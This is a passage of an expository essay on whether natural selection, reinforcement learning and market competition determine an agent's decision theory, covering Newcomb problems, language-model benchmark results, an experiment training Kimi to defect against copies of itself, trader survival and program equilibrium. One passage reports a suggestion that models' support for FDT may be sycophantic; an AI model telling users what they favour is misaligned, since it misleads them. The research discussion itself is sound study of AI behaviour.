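|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay put** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Climb a tree** | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| **Flee** | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The animal receives a signal that reliably shows whether a predator is present, but not which kind. A predator is a snake with probability 2/3 and a leopard with probability 1/3. When one is present, climbing yields about 2.67 offspring on average, fleeing 1.33 and staying put none. An animal that stays put when there is no predator and climbs when there is one averages 6.33 offspring. One that flees from every predator, because fleeing has the best worst case, averages 5.67. One that ignores the signal and always stays put averages 5.

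Okasha proves that this holds generally. A policy's expected fitness is a sum with one term for each signal, and the action an animal takes after a signal affects only that signal's term. The best policy therefore picks, for every signal, the action with the highest expected fitness given that signal. An animal with this policy behaves as if it updated its beliefs correctly and maximised expected utility. It may have no beliefs, since a simple rule such as "climb when the signal is unsafe" produces the same behaviour.

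The proof also assumes that expected offspring determine success, which fails when all members of a type share the same risk. Suppose one type always leaves 2 offspring, while another leaves 4 in mild years and 0.5 in harsh ones. If mild and harsh years are equally likely, the second type has the higher average, 2.25. But if all its members face the same weather, a mild year and a harsh year together only double its numbers (4 × 0.5 = 2), while the first type's numbers quadruple. Okasha concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve, but the case "is not watertight".

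Even where the argument works, it doesn't favour any of the three decision theories. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same policy, because climbing doesn't change which predator is nearby or give the animal evidence about it.

A more direct argument for CDT appears in informal discussions. Simple organisms can inherit a fixed response to each situation, but a complex environment presents too many situations for this to work. A successful organism would instead imagine taking each available action, predict the results and choose the action whose results it prefers. This is a plausible account of why animals plan, but an organism following EDT or FDT would also compare imagined actions. The theories differ over what else the organism should imagine changing along with its action, and this matters only in Newcomb-like problems. People who make the argument sometimes grant that selection may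 work against CDT in those problems.

Others argue that natural selection produces agents closer to FDT, or to the related updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. Selection acts on a policy's results over a whole lifetime, so it should favour agents that follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to at birth.

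Okasha's result doesn't cover transparent Newcomb problems, because his proof takes the probability of each signal as given, and in these problems an agent's policy affects which signals it receives. In Topper's version, an agent that sees both boxes full gets 11,000 by taking both and 10,000 by leaving the small one. But an agent whose policy is to take both hardly ever sees them full, and averages only 1,100. Selection would favour an agent that leaves the small box when both are full, since it averages 9,910.

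Revenge is the usual example from nature. Suppose a theft reduces the victim's fitness by 5 units and taking revenge reduces it by another 3. Revenge does not undo the theft, so a victim that cares only about its own payoff and will never meet the thief again does not retaliate. But thieves may avoid victims they expect to retaliate. If a thief judges correctly with probability p and robs only those it considers harmless, avengers lose an average of 8(1 − p) and the others lose 5p. Avengers do better if p is above about 62%.

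This supports the claim that selection can favour the updateless policy, but only when others can predict what an agent will do. If thieves robbed everyone equally often, avengers would lose more than other victims. The example also doesn't show that avengers reason updatelessly. Most people take revenge because they are angry, and a CDT agent with a strong enough taste for revenge would do the same. Where victims and thieves do meet again, concern for reputation could be enough to motivate revenge.

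Which agents count as copies also differs between FDT and natural selection. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma because they all follow the same procedure. Under FDT, it makes no difference whether two such agents are related. Now a mutation makes one agent defect. If the others cannot recognise the mutant, they still cooperate with it, so it gets 10 where they get 7 with each other. The shared procedure could not stop the mutation from spreading, but strong enough assortativity could.

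## Does training fix an AI system's decision procedure?

Defection can spread within a single AI system, much as a mutant defector spreads among cooperators that cannot recognise it. In reinforcement learning, a system acts many times, receives a numerical reward each time, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than its average. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and each independently cooperates 90% of the time. The system earns 3 more on average when it defects than when it cooperates, so training makes defection more common. The copy changes in the same way, so both end up defecting and earning 4.

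Selection between whole agents could have the opposite result. A system that cooperates with probability x scores 4 + 3x on average against its own copy. If developers trained many systems, let each play only its copies and kept those with the highest average scores, they would keep the most cooperative ones. Rewarding single actions therefore works like selection under random matching (σ = 0), while comparing whole systems that play their own copies works like selection with σ = 1.

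### Two ways to give credit in Newcomb's problem

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a learner takes one box with probability x. The predictor knows this policy but not which action the learner will draw from it, so she draws her prediction independently from the same policy. She therefore fills the opaque box with probability x, whatever the learner does.

| x | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average return of the policy |
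|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. A learner that gives credit to single actions therefore keeps lowering x, and its average return falls towards $1,000. A learner that compares whole policies looks at the last column, which is

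1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x).

This rises with x, so the learner ends up taking one box.

The two methods disagree because of a commitment effect. If R is the average return, then

dR/dx = −1,000 + 1,000,000 = 999,000.

The −1,000 is the learner's loss from taking one box more often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same, and the 1,000,000 is its gain from the predictor filling the box more often. Crediting single actions measures only the loss.

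The result changes if the prediction tracks the action itself, for instance because the predictor knows which random numbers the learner will use. If she foresees the actual choice 99% of the time, taking one box earns far more on average, so training that credits single actions also favours taking one box. If she foresees the choice in a share s of cases and draws her prediction independently in the rest, taking one box earns 1,000,000s − 1,000 more on average than taking two, which is positive when s is above 0.1%.

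Mixing experience from several policies can have the same effect. Suppose half the runs come from a version of the learner with x = 0.9 and half from one with x = 0.1. Most of the one-box choices come from the first version, for which the opaque box is usually full. Across all runs, one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000, but within each version, taking both boxes still earns $1,000 more. Which choice the training method favours therefore depends on which runs it compares.

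### What a value-based learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate how much reward each action brings and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards in these environments may depend on the learner's policy as well as on the action it takes.

They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable in the version where the predictor draws from the policy, because the opaque box is then always full and taking both would bring $1,000 more. Always taking both is ratifiable, because the opaque box is then empty and taking only that box would bring nothing.

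Their main theorem applies to a learner that, in the long run, almost always chooses an action whose estimated value is close to the highest, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the policy does settle, it settles on a strongly ratifiable one. Otherwise, the learner would correctly estimate that some other action was better and move towards it. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can therefore settle only on taking both boxes.

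When a learner's opponent uses the same policy as the learner, the ratifiable policies are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. In the coordination game where each player gets 2 if both play a and 1 if both play b, there are three: always playing a, always playing b, and playing a with probability 1/3. Learners that play their own copies face the same restriction as populations whose members can't see each other's preferences.

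The theorem also requires the learner to keep trying every action. A learner that stops exploring may never discover that taking two boxes brings $1,000 more, and may keep taking one. Bell and his colleagues prove that even without enough exploration, the actions a settled policy takes must all be equally good. This is a weaker condition, since any policy that always takes the same action meets it.

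Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best ones. An agent playing rock-paper-scissors against somebody who knows its policy should choose each move a third of the time, and some value-based learners find this policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the agent will be. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, tossing a fair coin averages 5, and this is the only ratifiable policy. But a learner that picks its favourite city except for rare experiments can't converge, because it never mixes evenly. If it goes to the other city 1% of the time, Death nearly always finds it, and it averages about 0.2.

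Learners that mix more smoothly can fail too. Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often, but any learner near that policy tends to move away from it. They proved that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles on it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a loss worth −10, against an opponent that plays each move as often as the learner does. Some learners switched between moves in cycles that kept getting longer.

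A practical example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful driving looks better in this experiment. Once many careful cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers cut them off, and journeys take longer than the experiment suggested. To account for this, a developer would have to test driving policies after other people had learned what they were.

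Learners did better on Newcomb's problem in earlier experiments. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that unmodified algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility, which for this problem usually means taking one box. This doesn't contradict the theorem if the predictor tracks the action. Bell et al. point out that most versions of the problem have such a predictor, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle these versions.

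### Repeating what has worked

Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, argued in 2018 that doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory. Bell and colleagues describe the learner in this line of work as assigning values to whatever it chooses, such as a whole policy, and converging on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers. In their own model, the learner chooses a policy but assigns values to the separate actions the policy produces.

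In Newcomb's problem, the argument works for a learner that commits to "always one box" for a while, then to "always both boxes", and compares the results. The learner must try each policy often enough to estimate its average payoff, and the predictor must respond to the policy in use. If the predictor still expected the previous policy, switching from one box to both would look profitable at first.

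A learner that repeats what has worked can also reach different choices in the same problem, depending on whose experience it uses. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that smokes in some years and abstains in others either has the lesion throughout or never has it, so its own record gives it no reason to abstain. If it pooled the records of many agents, it would find more cancer among smokers, and repeating what had gone well for others would mean not smoking.

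*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows that when an agent's reward comes from an overseer's judgement, two decision theories guide the agent: its own and the one the overseer uses to evaluate actions. Suppose the overseer in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box and scores each choice by its expected payoff. An overseer using EDT treats one-boxing as evidence that the box is full, so it scores one-boxing higher. An overseer using CDT assigns the same probability to a full box whichever choice the agent makes, so it scores two-boxing higher. So the same learning algorithm would learn to one-box from the first overseer and two-box from the second.

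Developers could also build learners that evaluate policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent allows for rewards that depend on its policy, and it plans for the worst case among the environments it considers possible. The result about ratifiable policies therefore applies to a widely used family of methods, and it would not apply if a developer chose a different one.

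### When the learner's objective is under selection

Selection can also act on what a learner tries to achieve. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of learners who play the same game for many rounds. A learner's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, the learner considers a slightly altered strategy and adopts it if doing so would better serve its objective against the opponent's current strategy.

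Selfish learners try to raise their own payoff. Their fairness-minded rivals mostly try to raise the two players' combined payoff when the payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap when one player is far ahead.

In one version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. McAvoy and his colleagues ran 100,000 pairs of selfish learners from random starting strategies. About 6% ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one learner in each pair was fairness-minded instead, most pairs ended in cooperation.

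The fairness-minded learner can even lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Mutual defection gives both equal but low payoffs, so the fairness-minded learner begins to cooperate occasionally, at some loss to itself. It then learns to cooperate more after its partner has cooperated. Once this makes cooperation profitable, the selfish partner learns to cooperate too. The fairness-minded objective has the effect of a commitment even if the partner cannot see it, because the partner learns from the behaviour it produces.

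McAvoy and his colleagues then let the two kinds of learner compete, with the more successful kind becoming more common. The result depended on how many learning steps a pair had before selection measured their payoffs:

- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learners won, because the early losses from cooperation outweighed the later gains.
- With somewhat more steps, whichever kind was common enough at the start won.
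- After about 60 steps, fairness-minded learners took over, even from 0.1% of the population.

The same pattern appeared in most of the other games. The exceptions were games where selfish learners already did well. In one of them, the hero game, the two players do best if they choose different actions, but both want the same role. Pairs of selfish learners reached the highest possible average payoff, though they often shared it unequally. Fairness-minded learners shared it equally but could not raise the average, so selection did not favour them.

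Both objectives were necessary. Learners that optimised only for the total payoff cooperated while selfish partners exploited them, and learners that optimised only for equality often got equal but low payoffs. McAvoy and his co-authors also re-examined an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Against either of two programs, people would have earned the most by always cooperating. But cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against a generous program and stayed at about a third against one that took the larger share, as one would expect of people who care about fairness.

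These results extend the economists' argument about preferences to agents that are still learning. Only a few learning rules competed, so the results don't show that this particular objective would survive against every alternative. For AI systems, a learning rule's success depends partly on whether developers use it again. Developers who judged training methods by short tests would tend to keep selfish learners, but they might drop them if they tested longer interactions.

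### What language models say about decision theory

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and only later from rewards. Researchers can ask them directly which decision theory they favour, and in 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for this purpose. According to Epoch AI, DTBench, the benchmark built on this set, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands what each theory recommends, and 130 are about its own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box.

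Later models have mostly favoured alternatives to CDT. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and his co-authors with finding this trend first. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers when asked which decision theory is correct. An informal poll, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that all the major models would take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

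DTBench doesn't distinguish well between EDT and FDT, because they agree on most of its questions. Emery Cooper, who helped create it, reviewed 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and found that EDT and FDT clearly differed on only two or three. A high "EDT" score therefore mainly shows that a model rejects CDT's answers, and it doesn't show how the model would choose.

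### What language models choose

Kundu and colleagues asked nine models to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each model ten times at each level. When the prompt said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
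|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%, always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | mixes at every level, and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first row behave roughly as EDT would recommend if similarity measures how closely the two choices are linked. Suppose that both players would normally cooperate, and that if one switches to defection, the other does the same with probability b. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Switching therefore has an expected payoff of 10 − 6b, which is less than the 7 from cooperating when b is above 1/2.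 Kundu et al. derive the same threshold for their own prisoner's dilemma.

The models' written reasoning fits this account. Most of it was about their own payoff, and very little was about the total for both players. As similarity rose, more of it treated the two choices as linked. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as CDT recommends.

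Other results suggest that some models were responding to the word "similarity" and not to evidence of a correlation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Other prompts said the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score gives an agent no reason to cooperate under EDT, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, and when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

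The payoffs in these tests were also only numbers in a prompt, so the models' choices had no effect on the models themselves. Kundu and his colleagues tested relatively inexpensive models, so those models' defections don't contradict the answers Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give. To find a gap between a model's answers and its actions, researchers need to test both in the same model.

### Training a model to defect against its copy

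The Kimi experiment did this with a model whose payoffs affected its training. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against other runs of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. An agent that defected against a cooperator usually got 2, while the cooperator lost 1. The researchers presented the games as stories, such as two market stalls choosing whether to hold or cut their prices, and told the model that the other player was another instance of itself reading the same sheet.

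For each of 32 prompts, the researchers sampled 16 runs at a time. They scored each run by how it would have done on average against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. If Kimi cooperates 90% of the time, a cooperating run averages

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

while a defecting run averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defection is therefore always above average and cooperation below it. In an early run, Kimi reasoned that its copy would choose as it did, and held its price. The researchers continued for 70 steps, by which time training had converged on defection.

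Kimi's opinions changed along with its behaviour. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Training on a single kind of problem also affected the model's answers about other kinds. Only 3 of the 24 answers were about prisoner's dilemmas with copies, while 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, and the rest were about stag hunts or abstract questions.

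Training changed Kimi's opinion much less than its behaviour. One DTBench question mentions that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a survey of LessWrong users, and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi answered "CDT" 12% of the time before training and 25% afterwards, even though it had learned to defect against its copies.

In the comments below the post, some readers objected that a method that lowers a model's average reward has gone wrong. Others replied that standard methods improve a policy against fixed opponents, as one would expect from the theorem of Bell and colleagues. The trained Kimi would score higher against the original than the original does against itself, even though two trained copies playing each other score lower than two originals. Subtracting the group's average does not cause this, since it reduces noise in the updates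 without changing their average direction.

If each run were rewarded with the pair's total score, credit to single actions would favour cooperation instead. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, so cooperating always adds 1 point to the total. Participants in the discussion also considered evolution strategies, in which developers make random changes to a model's weights and reinforce the versions that score well. If each version plays against an exact copy of itself, the cooperative versions do better, as in selection between whole agents.

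### Imitation and design as rival explanations

Rewards for single actions favour CDT in twin dilemmas, yet the most capable models tend to reject it. This may be because they imitate human text. Much of the informal writing about Newcomb's problem comes from LessWrong and similar communities, where one-boxing is popular, so a model that imitates it would favour one-boxing without any Newcomb-like training. The poll's author considers this explanation, along with the possibilities that one-boxing is easier to defend in words and that the human raters used in training prefer it. A commenter on the Kimi experiment adds that people who ask about FDT usually like it, so a model's support for it might be sycophantic.

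Kimi's answers give some support to the idea that context matters. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20 answers that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never said yes, before or after training. Mentioning LessWrong was apparently enough to bring back the arguments for cooperation. Imitation does not explain everything, though, because many of the model's answers changed after 70 steps of reinforcement, while its stock of human text stayed the same.

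Developers may also choose a model's attitudes or train it to work with copies of itself. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since systems that sabotage each other are little use to customers. Rewarding a group of agents for its joint result would encourage cooperation, but it would not necessarily teach them EDT or FDT, because a CDT agent that cared about the group's result would cooperate too. Even a developer who followed CDT could want its systems to cooperate with each other, because the training would cause all of them to cooperate.

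The evidence does not show how much each of these causes contributes. One of DTBench's developers takes the trend away from CDT to suggest that companies are not yet doing much of the kind of training that changed Kimi. The researchers who ran the experiment think it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on such direct copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker in ordinary multi-agent training, but have no estimate of its size.

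### Behaviour on problems outside training

Those who think training fixes the decision procedure can cite the theorem about ratifiable policies and the spread of CDT answers in Kimi. A general way of reasoning may be easier to learn than a separate habit for each problem. Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that models that seek reward are likely to follow CDT. If so, training on a few kinds of interaction could determine what a system does in many others.

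But the theorem restricts the policy only in situations the learner keeps returning to, so we can't use it to predict what a system will do in a situation that never came up in training. And since quite different agents can behave alike, even perfect knowledge of how a system behaves in training may not reveal its decision procedure.

An agent following EDT can also learn to defect against its copy. Suppose the two copies randomise independently with the same cooperation rate x, and each initially thinks every x from 0 to 1 equally likely. Cooperating is evidence of a high x, so an agent that cooperates puts the chance that its copy cooperates at 2/3, while one that defects puts it at 1/3. In the dilemma with payoffs of 7, 1, 10 and 4, cooperating is then worth 1 + 6 × 2/3 = 5 and defecting 4 + 6 × 1/3 = 6, so the agent defects. An agent that knew x exactly would learn nothing about its copy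 from its own choice, and would gain 3 by defecting. Under EDT, the agent cooperates only if its choice is strong enough evidence of its copy's choice, as when it is sure that x is either 0 or 1 but not which.

Training on the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor samples from the system's policy could therefore produce at least three kinds of system that take both boxes. One follows CDT. Another follows EDT but knows its own policy so well that its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. A third has only learned the habit of taking both boxes. If these systems later faced a predictor who knew their random numbers and predicted their actual choice with 99% accuracy, the EDT system would take one box and average $990,000, provided it knew how the predictor worked. The other two would take both boxes and average $11,000.

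## Does competition between deployed agents fix it?

Once a developer has released an AI agent, people keep using it if it gets good results and drop it if it doesn't. Economists have long said that markets select firms in a similar way. Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that do not maximise profit, so economists can assume that firms maximise profit even if no manager does the calculation.

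Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its motives, and that to do so it only has to do better than its actual competitors. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still travelling, and they look as if they planned ahead even though they chose it by luck.

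A firm that maximises expected profit may not survive. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe this result from Dutta and Radner (1999). Owners who want the highest expected dividends withdraw money whenever the firm's reserves reach a certain level. Suppose a firm gains 1 unit in 60% of years and loses 1 in the rest, and its owners never let reserves rise above 10. Ten losing years in a row will bankrupt it, and given enough time such a run is certain to occur. If the same firm started with 10 units and never paid a dividend, it would have a 98% chance of lasting forever.

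### Which traders take over a market

Economists have more exact results about traders. Suppose two traders start with 100 units each and bet all their wealth in every round on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The first believes the chance of heads is 60%, so it puts 60 units on heads and 40 on tails. The second believes the chance is 50%, so it puts 50 on each. The traders then split the pool of 200 in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

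| | First trader's wealth | Second trader's wealth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After heads** | 109.1 | 90.9 | 1.2 |
| **After tails** | 88.9 | 111.1 | 0.8 |

In every later round, heads again multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average of

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the first trader has 7.5 times as much as the second.

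This is a simple case of a model in Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. The price of a claim that pays 1 unit on heads equals the share of all money bet on heads, which is an average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. The price starts at 0.55, reaches about 0.59 when the first trader has 7.5 times the second's wealth, and tends towards 0.60. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change by the same formula as a Bayesian's confidence in rival hypotheses.

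Such a market can only be as accurate as its best trader. If one trader believed 70% and the other 50%, the second would slowly take over because its belief is slightly closer to the truth by the relevant measure. The price would then settle at 0.50. Bad luck can also keep the accurate trader behind for a long time. After 100 rounds, it is behind if heads has come up 55 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 18%. After 1,000 rounds, the probability that it is behind is below 0.1%.

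A trader with accurate beliefs can still fail if it bets badly. A trader that knew the true odds and wanted the highest expected wealth after each round would put everything on heads at a price of 0.55, and would lose it all the first time the coin landed tails. In 1992, Blume and Easley proved that when all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth eventually own everything. If no trader follows this rule, those with less accurate beliefs can beat those with more accurate ones.

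That result treats savings as fixed. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) lets traders choose how much to save. He finds that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out those who do not. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the result to every efficient allocation of consumption, and so to any complete market, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible future event. A trader's survival then depends on

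ln β − I,

where β is its discount factor, the weight it puts on consumption one period later, and I measures how far its beliefs are from the truth. Any trader with a lower total than another eventually loses everything. Attitudes to risk make no difference, as long as every trader is averse to risk and would give up a great deal to avoid having nothing.

A more patient trader can therefore beat a more accurate one. In the coin market, I is zero for the accurate trader and 0.020 for the other. If the accurate trader reinvests 96% of its wealth each round and the other reinvests 99%, their totals are about −0.041 and −0.030, so the less accurate trader ends up with almost all the wealth.

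When markets are incomplete, accurate traders can lose even if everyone is equally patient. Optimists may push the price of an asset so high that traders with correct beliefs do best by saving little and spending their money now. Their share of wealth then shrinks towards zero.

These theorems describe selection for beliefs, patience and betting rules, not for decision procedures. A trader's bet neither changes how the coin lands nor gives evidence about it. If the trader also assumes that its bet doesn't affect prices, it faces no Newcomb-like problem, so agents with the same beliefs and preferences would place the same bets whether they followed CDT, EDT or FDT.

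Copies of one trading program are in a different position, because their orders move together and the price moves with them. If both firms in the two-firm market run the same software and know it, each produces 0.333 and earns 0.111 when the software follows CDT, but produces 0.25 and earns 0.125 when it follows FDT. Competition could favour FDT here, but only because the copies depend on each other's output.

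### Owners who choose their managers' preferences

In a market with few firms, an owner can gain from the commitment effect by hiring a manager whose goals differ from hers. The economists John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman both studied such strategic delegation in 1985. In an example from *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009), a firm considers entering a monopolist's market. The newcomer knows that if it enters, the monopolist will make more profit by tolerating it than by fighting, so it enters. But if the monopolist's manager were known to care more about dominating the market than about profit, the newcomer would expect a fight and stay out.

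In Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), two owners choose their managers' incentives before the managers choose how much to produce. Each manager maximises a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue. A manager rewarded for revenue gives less weight to costs, and so chooses output as if each unit cost less to make than it does.

Let d be this imaginary reduction in cost, and suppose that price minus true unit cost equals 1 minus total output. If both managers know both contracts, firm i produces

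(1 + 2d_i − d_j)/3.

Raising d_i by 0.1 increases firm i's output by 0.067 and lowers its rival's by 0.033. Owner i earns the most by choosing d_i = (1 − d_j)/4, so the best d against a plain profit-maximiser is 0.25. When both owners delegate, each chooses 0.2. The table shows the profit of the firm whose manager is named in the row label.

| | Rival rewards sales (d = 0.2) | Rival maximises profit (d = 0) |
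|---|---|---|
| **Rewards sales (d = 0.2)** | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| **Maximises profit (d = 0)** | 0.071 | 0.111 |

An owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the rival owner does, but when both do it they earn 0.080 each, compared with 0.111 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma much like the one between spiteful firms, although spiteful firms with the stable α still earn 0.094. They earn more because a manager rewarded for sales cuts output by half a unit when a rival produces one more unit, while a spiteful manager cuts it by only a third. Aggression therefore gains less against spiteful managers, and selection stops at a milder level of it.

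Fershtman and Judd also find that delegation can raise profits when firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. A firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same, so owners penalise sales, and both firms earn more than two profit-maximising firms would. In the quantity model, the best d falls from 0.2 with two firms to about 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred, because each firm has less influence on the others as their number grows.

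An owner could avoid this contest by ordering the manager to produce exactly 0.333. The rival would then gain nothing from an aggressive manager, because the owner's manager would not cut output in response. But owners who cannot foresee demand or costs want a manager who can adjust output, and a rival can push such a manager into producing less. DiGiovanni and colleagues found a similar trade-off between fixed-action and responsive agents.

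### Evidence from executives' pay

A secret contract, like a hidden preference, has no commitment effect. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, tested this using a change in American law. From 2006 and 2007, public companies had to publish details of how they paid their top executives. Bloomfield sorted industries by whether rivals tend to respond to a firm's aggressive behaviour by holding back, as in the quantity model, or by fighting back, as in the price model.

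In industries where rivals hold back, only about 15% of firms rewarded their chief executives for revenue before disclosure became compulsory. About 10% of firms began to do so in the first year of compulsory disclosure. Over 15% of firms with above-median market shares made this change, compared with under 7% of the rest, as one would expect if only large firms can influence their rivals. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries where rivals fight back.

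Competitors also seem to have responded. After disclosure became compulsory, firms in the first group of industries had production costs about 2.6% lower when their rivals' reliance on revenue-based pay was one standard deviation higher. There was no such link before. Companies may have had other reasons to change how they paid executives, and industries are hard to classify this way. But companies changed their contracts when the rule reached them, and the study found no matching change in rewards for earnings or cash flow.

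### How delegation differs from selection

An owner judges a contract by the profit it brings after the rival has responded to it. Similarly, selection favours visible preferences according to the fitness they bring after others have responded to them. The manager's incentives therefore correspond to subjective preferences, and the owner's profit corresponds to fitness. The manager's income plays no part, because owners in the model pay managers only enough to stop them taking another job.

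But an owner, unlike selection, can plan. Spite spreads only if a spiteful mutant appears and leaves more offspring, whereas an owner can work out the best contract for a market that doesn't exist yet and adopt it in one step. An owner can also foresee that everyone will end up with 0.080, but foreseeing it doesn't help without a binding agreement, because rewarding sales is more profitable whatever the other owner does.

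The developer of an AI agent is in the owner's position but has more to choose from. The developer can set the agent's goals, which games the agent plays by a fixed rule, and perhaps its decision procedure. A competitive market would pressure developers to make good choices, but as with preferences, several designs would often do equally well.

### Agents that read each other's code

Just as a company can publish a manager's contract, a developer can publish an agent's whole program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

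Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain the idea with a program called CliqueBot (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 1, 10 and 4, two CliqueBots earn 7 each. A player who replaced one of them with a different program would face a defector and earn at most 4, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection by two programs that always defect is also a program equilibrium.

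CliqueBot is a secret handshake that no mimic can fake, since a program with the same code would cooperate too. But if two developers write CliqueBots that differ by a single space, their programs defect against each other. If the first version makes up a share x of the population and the second makes up the rest, the first averages 4 + 3x and the second 7 − 3x. Neither version is better, but whichever is more common drives out the other.

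DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", can cooperate with programs written differently from itself. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. A short enough proof that the DupocBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

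DupocBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate. In a population of DupocBots, these programs earn 7, the same as DupocBot, so they can spread by chance. Once they make up more than half of the population, a defector earns more than 7 and can invade. CliqueBot prevents this drift by defecting against unconditional cooperators, but gives up the benefits of cooperating with them.

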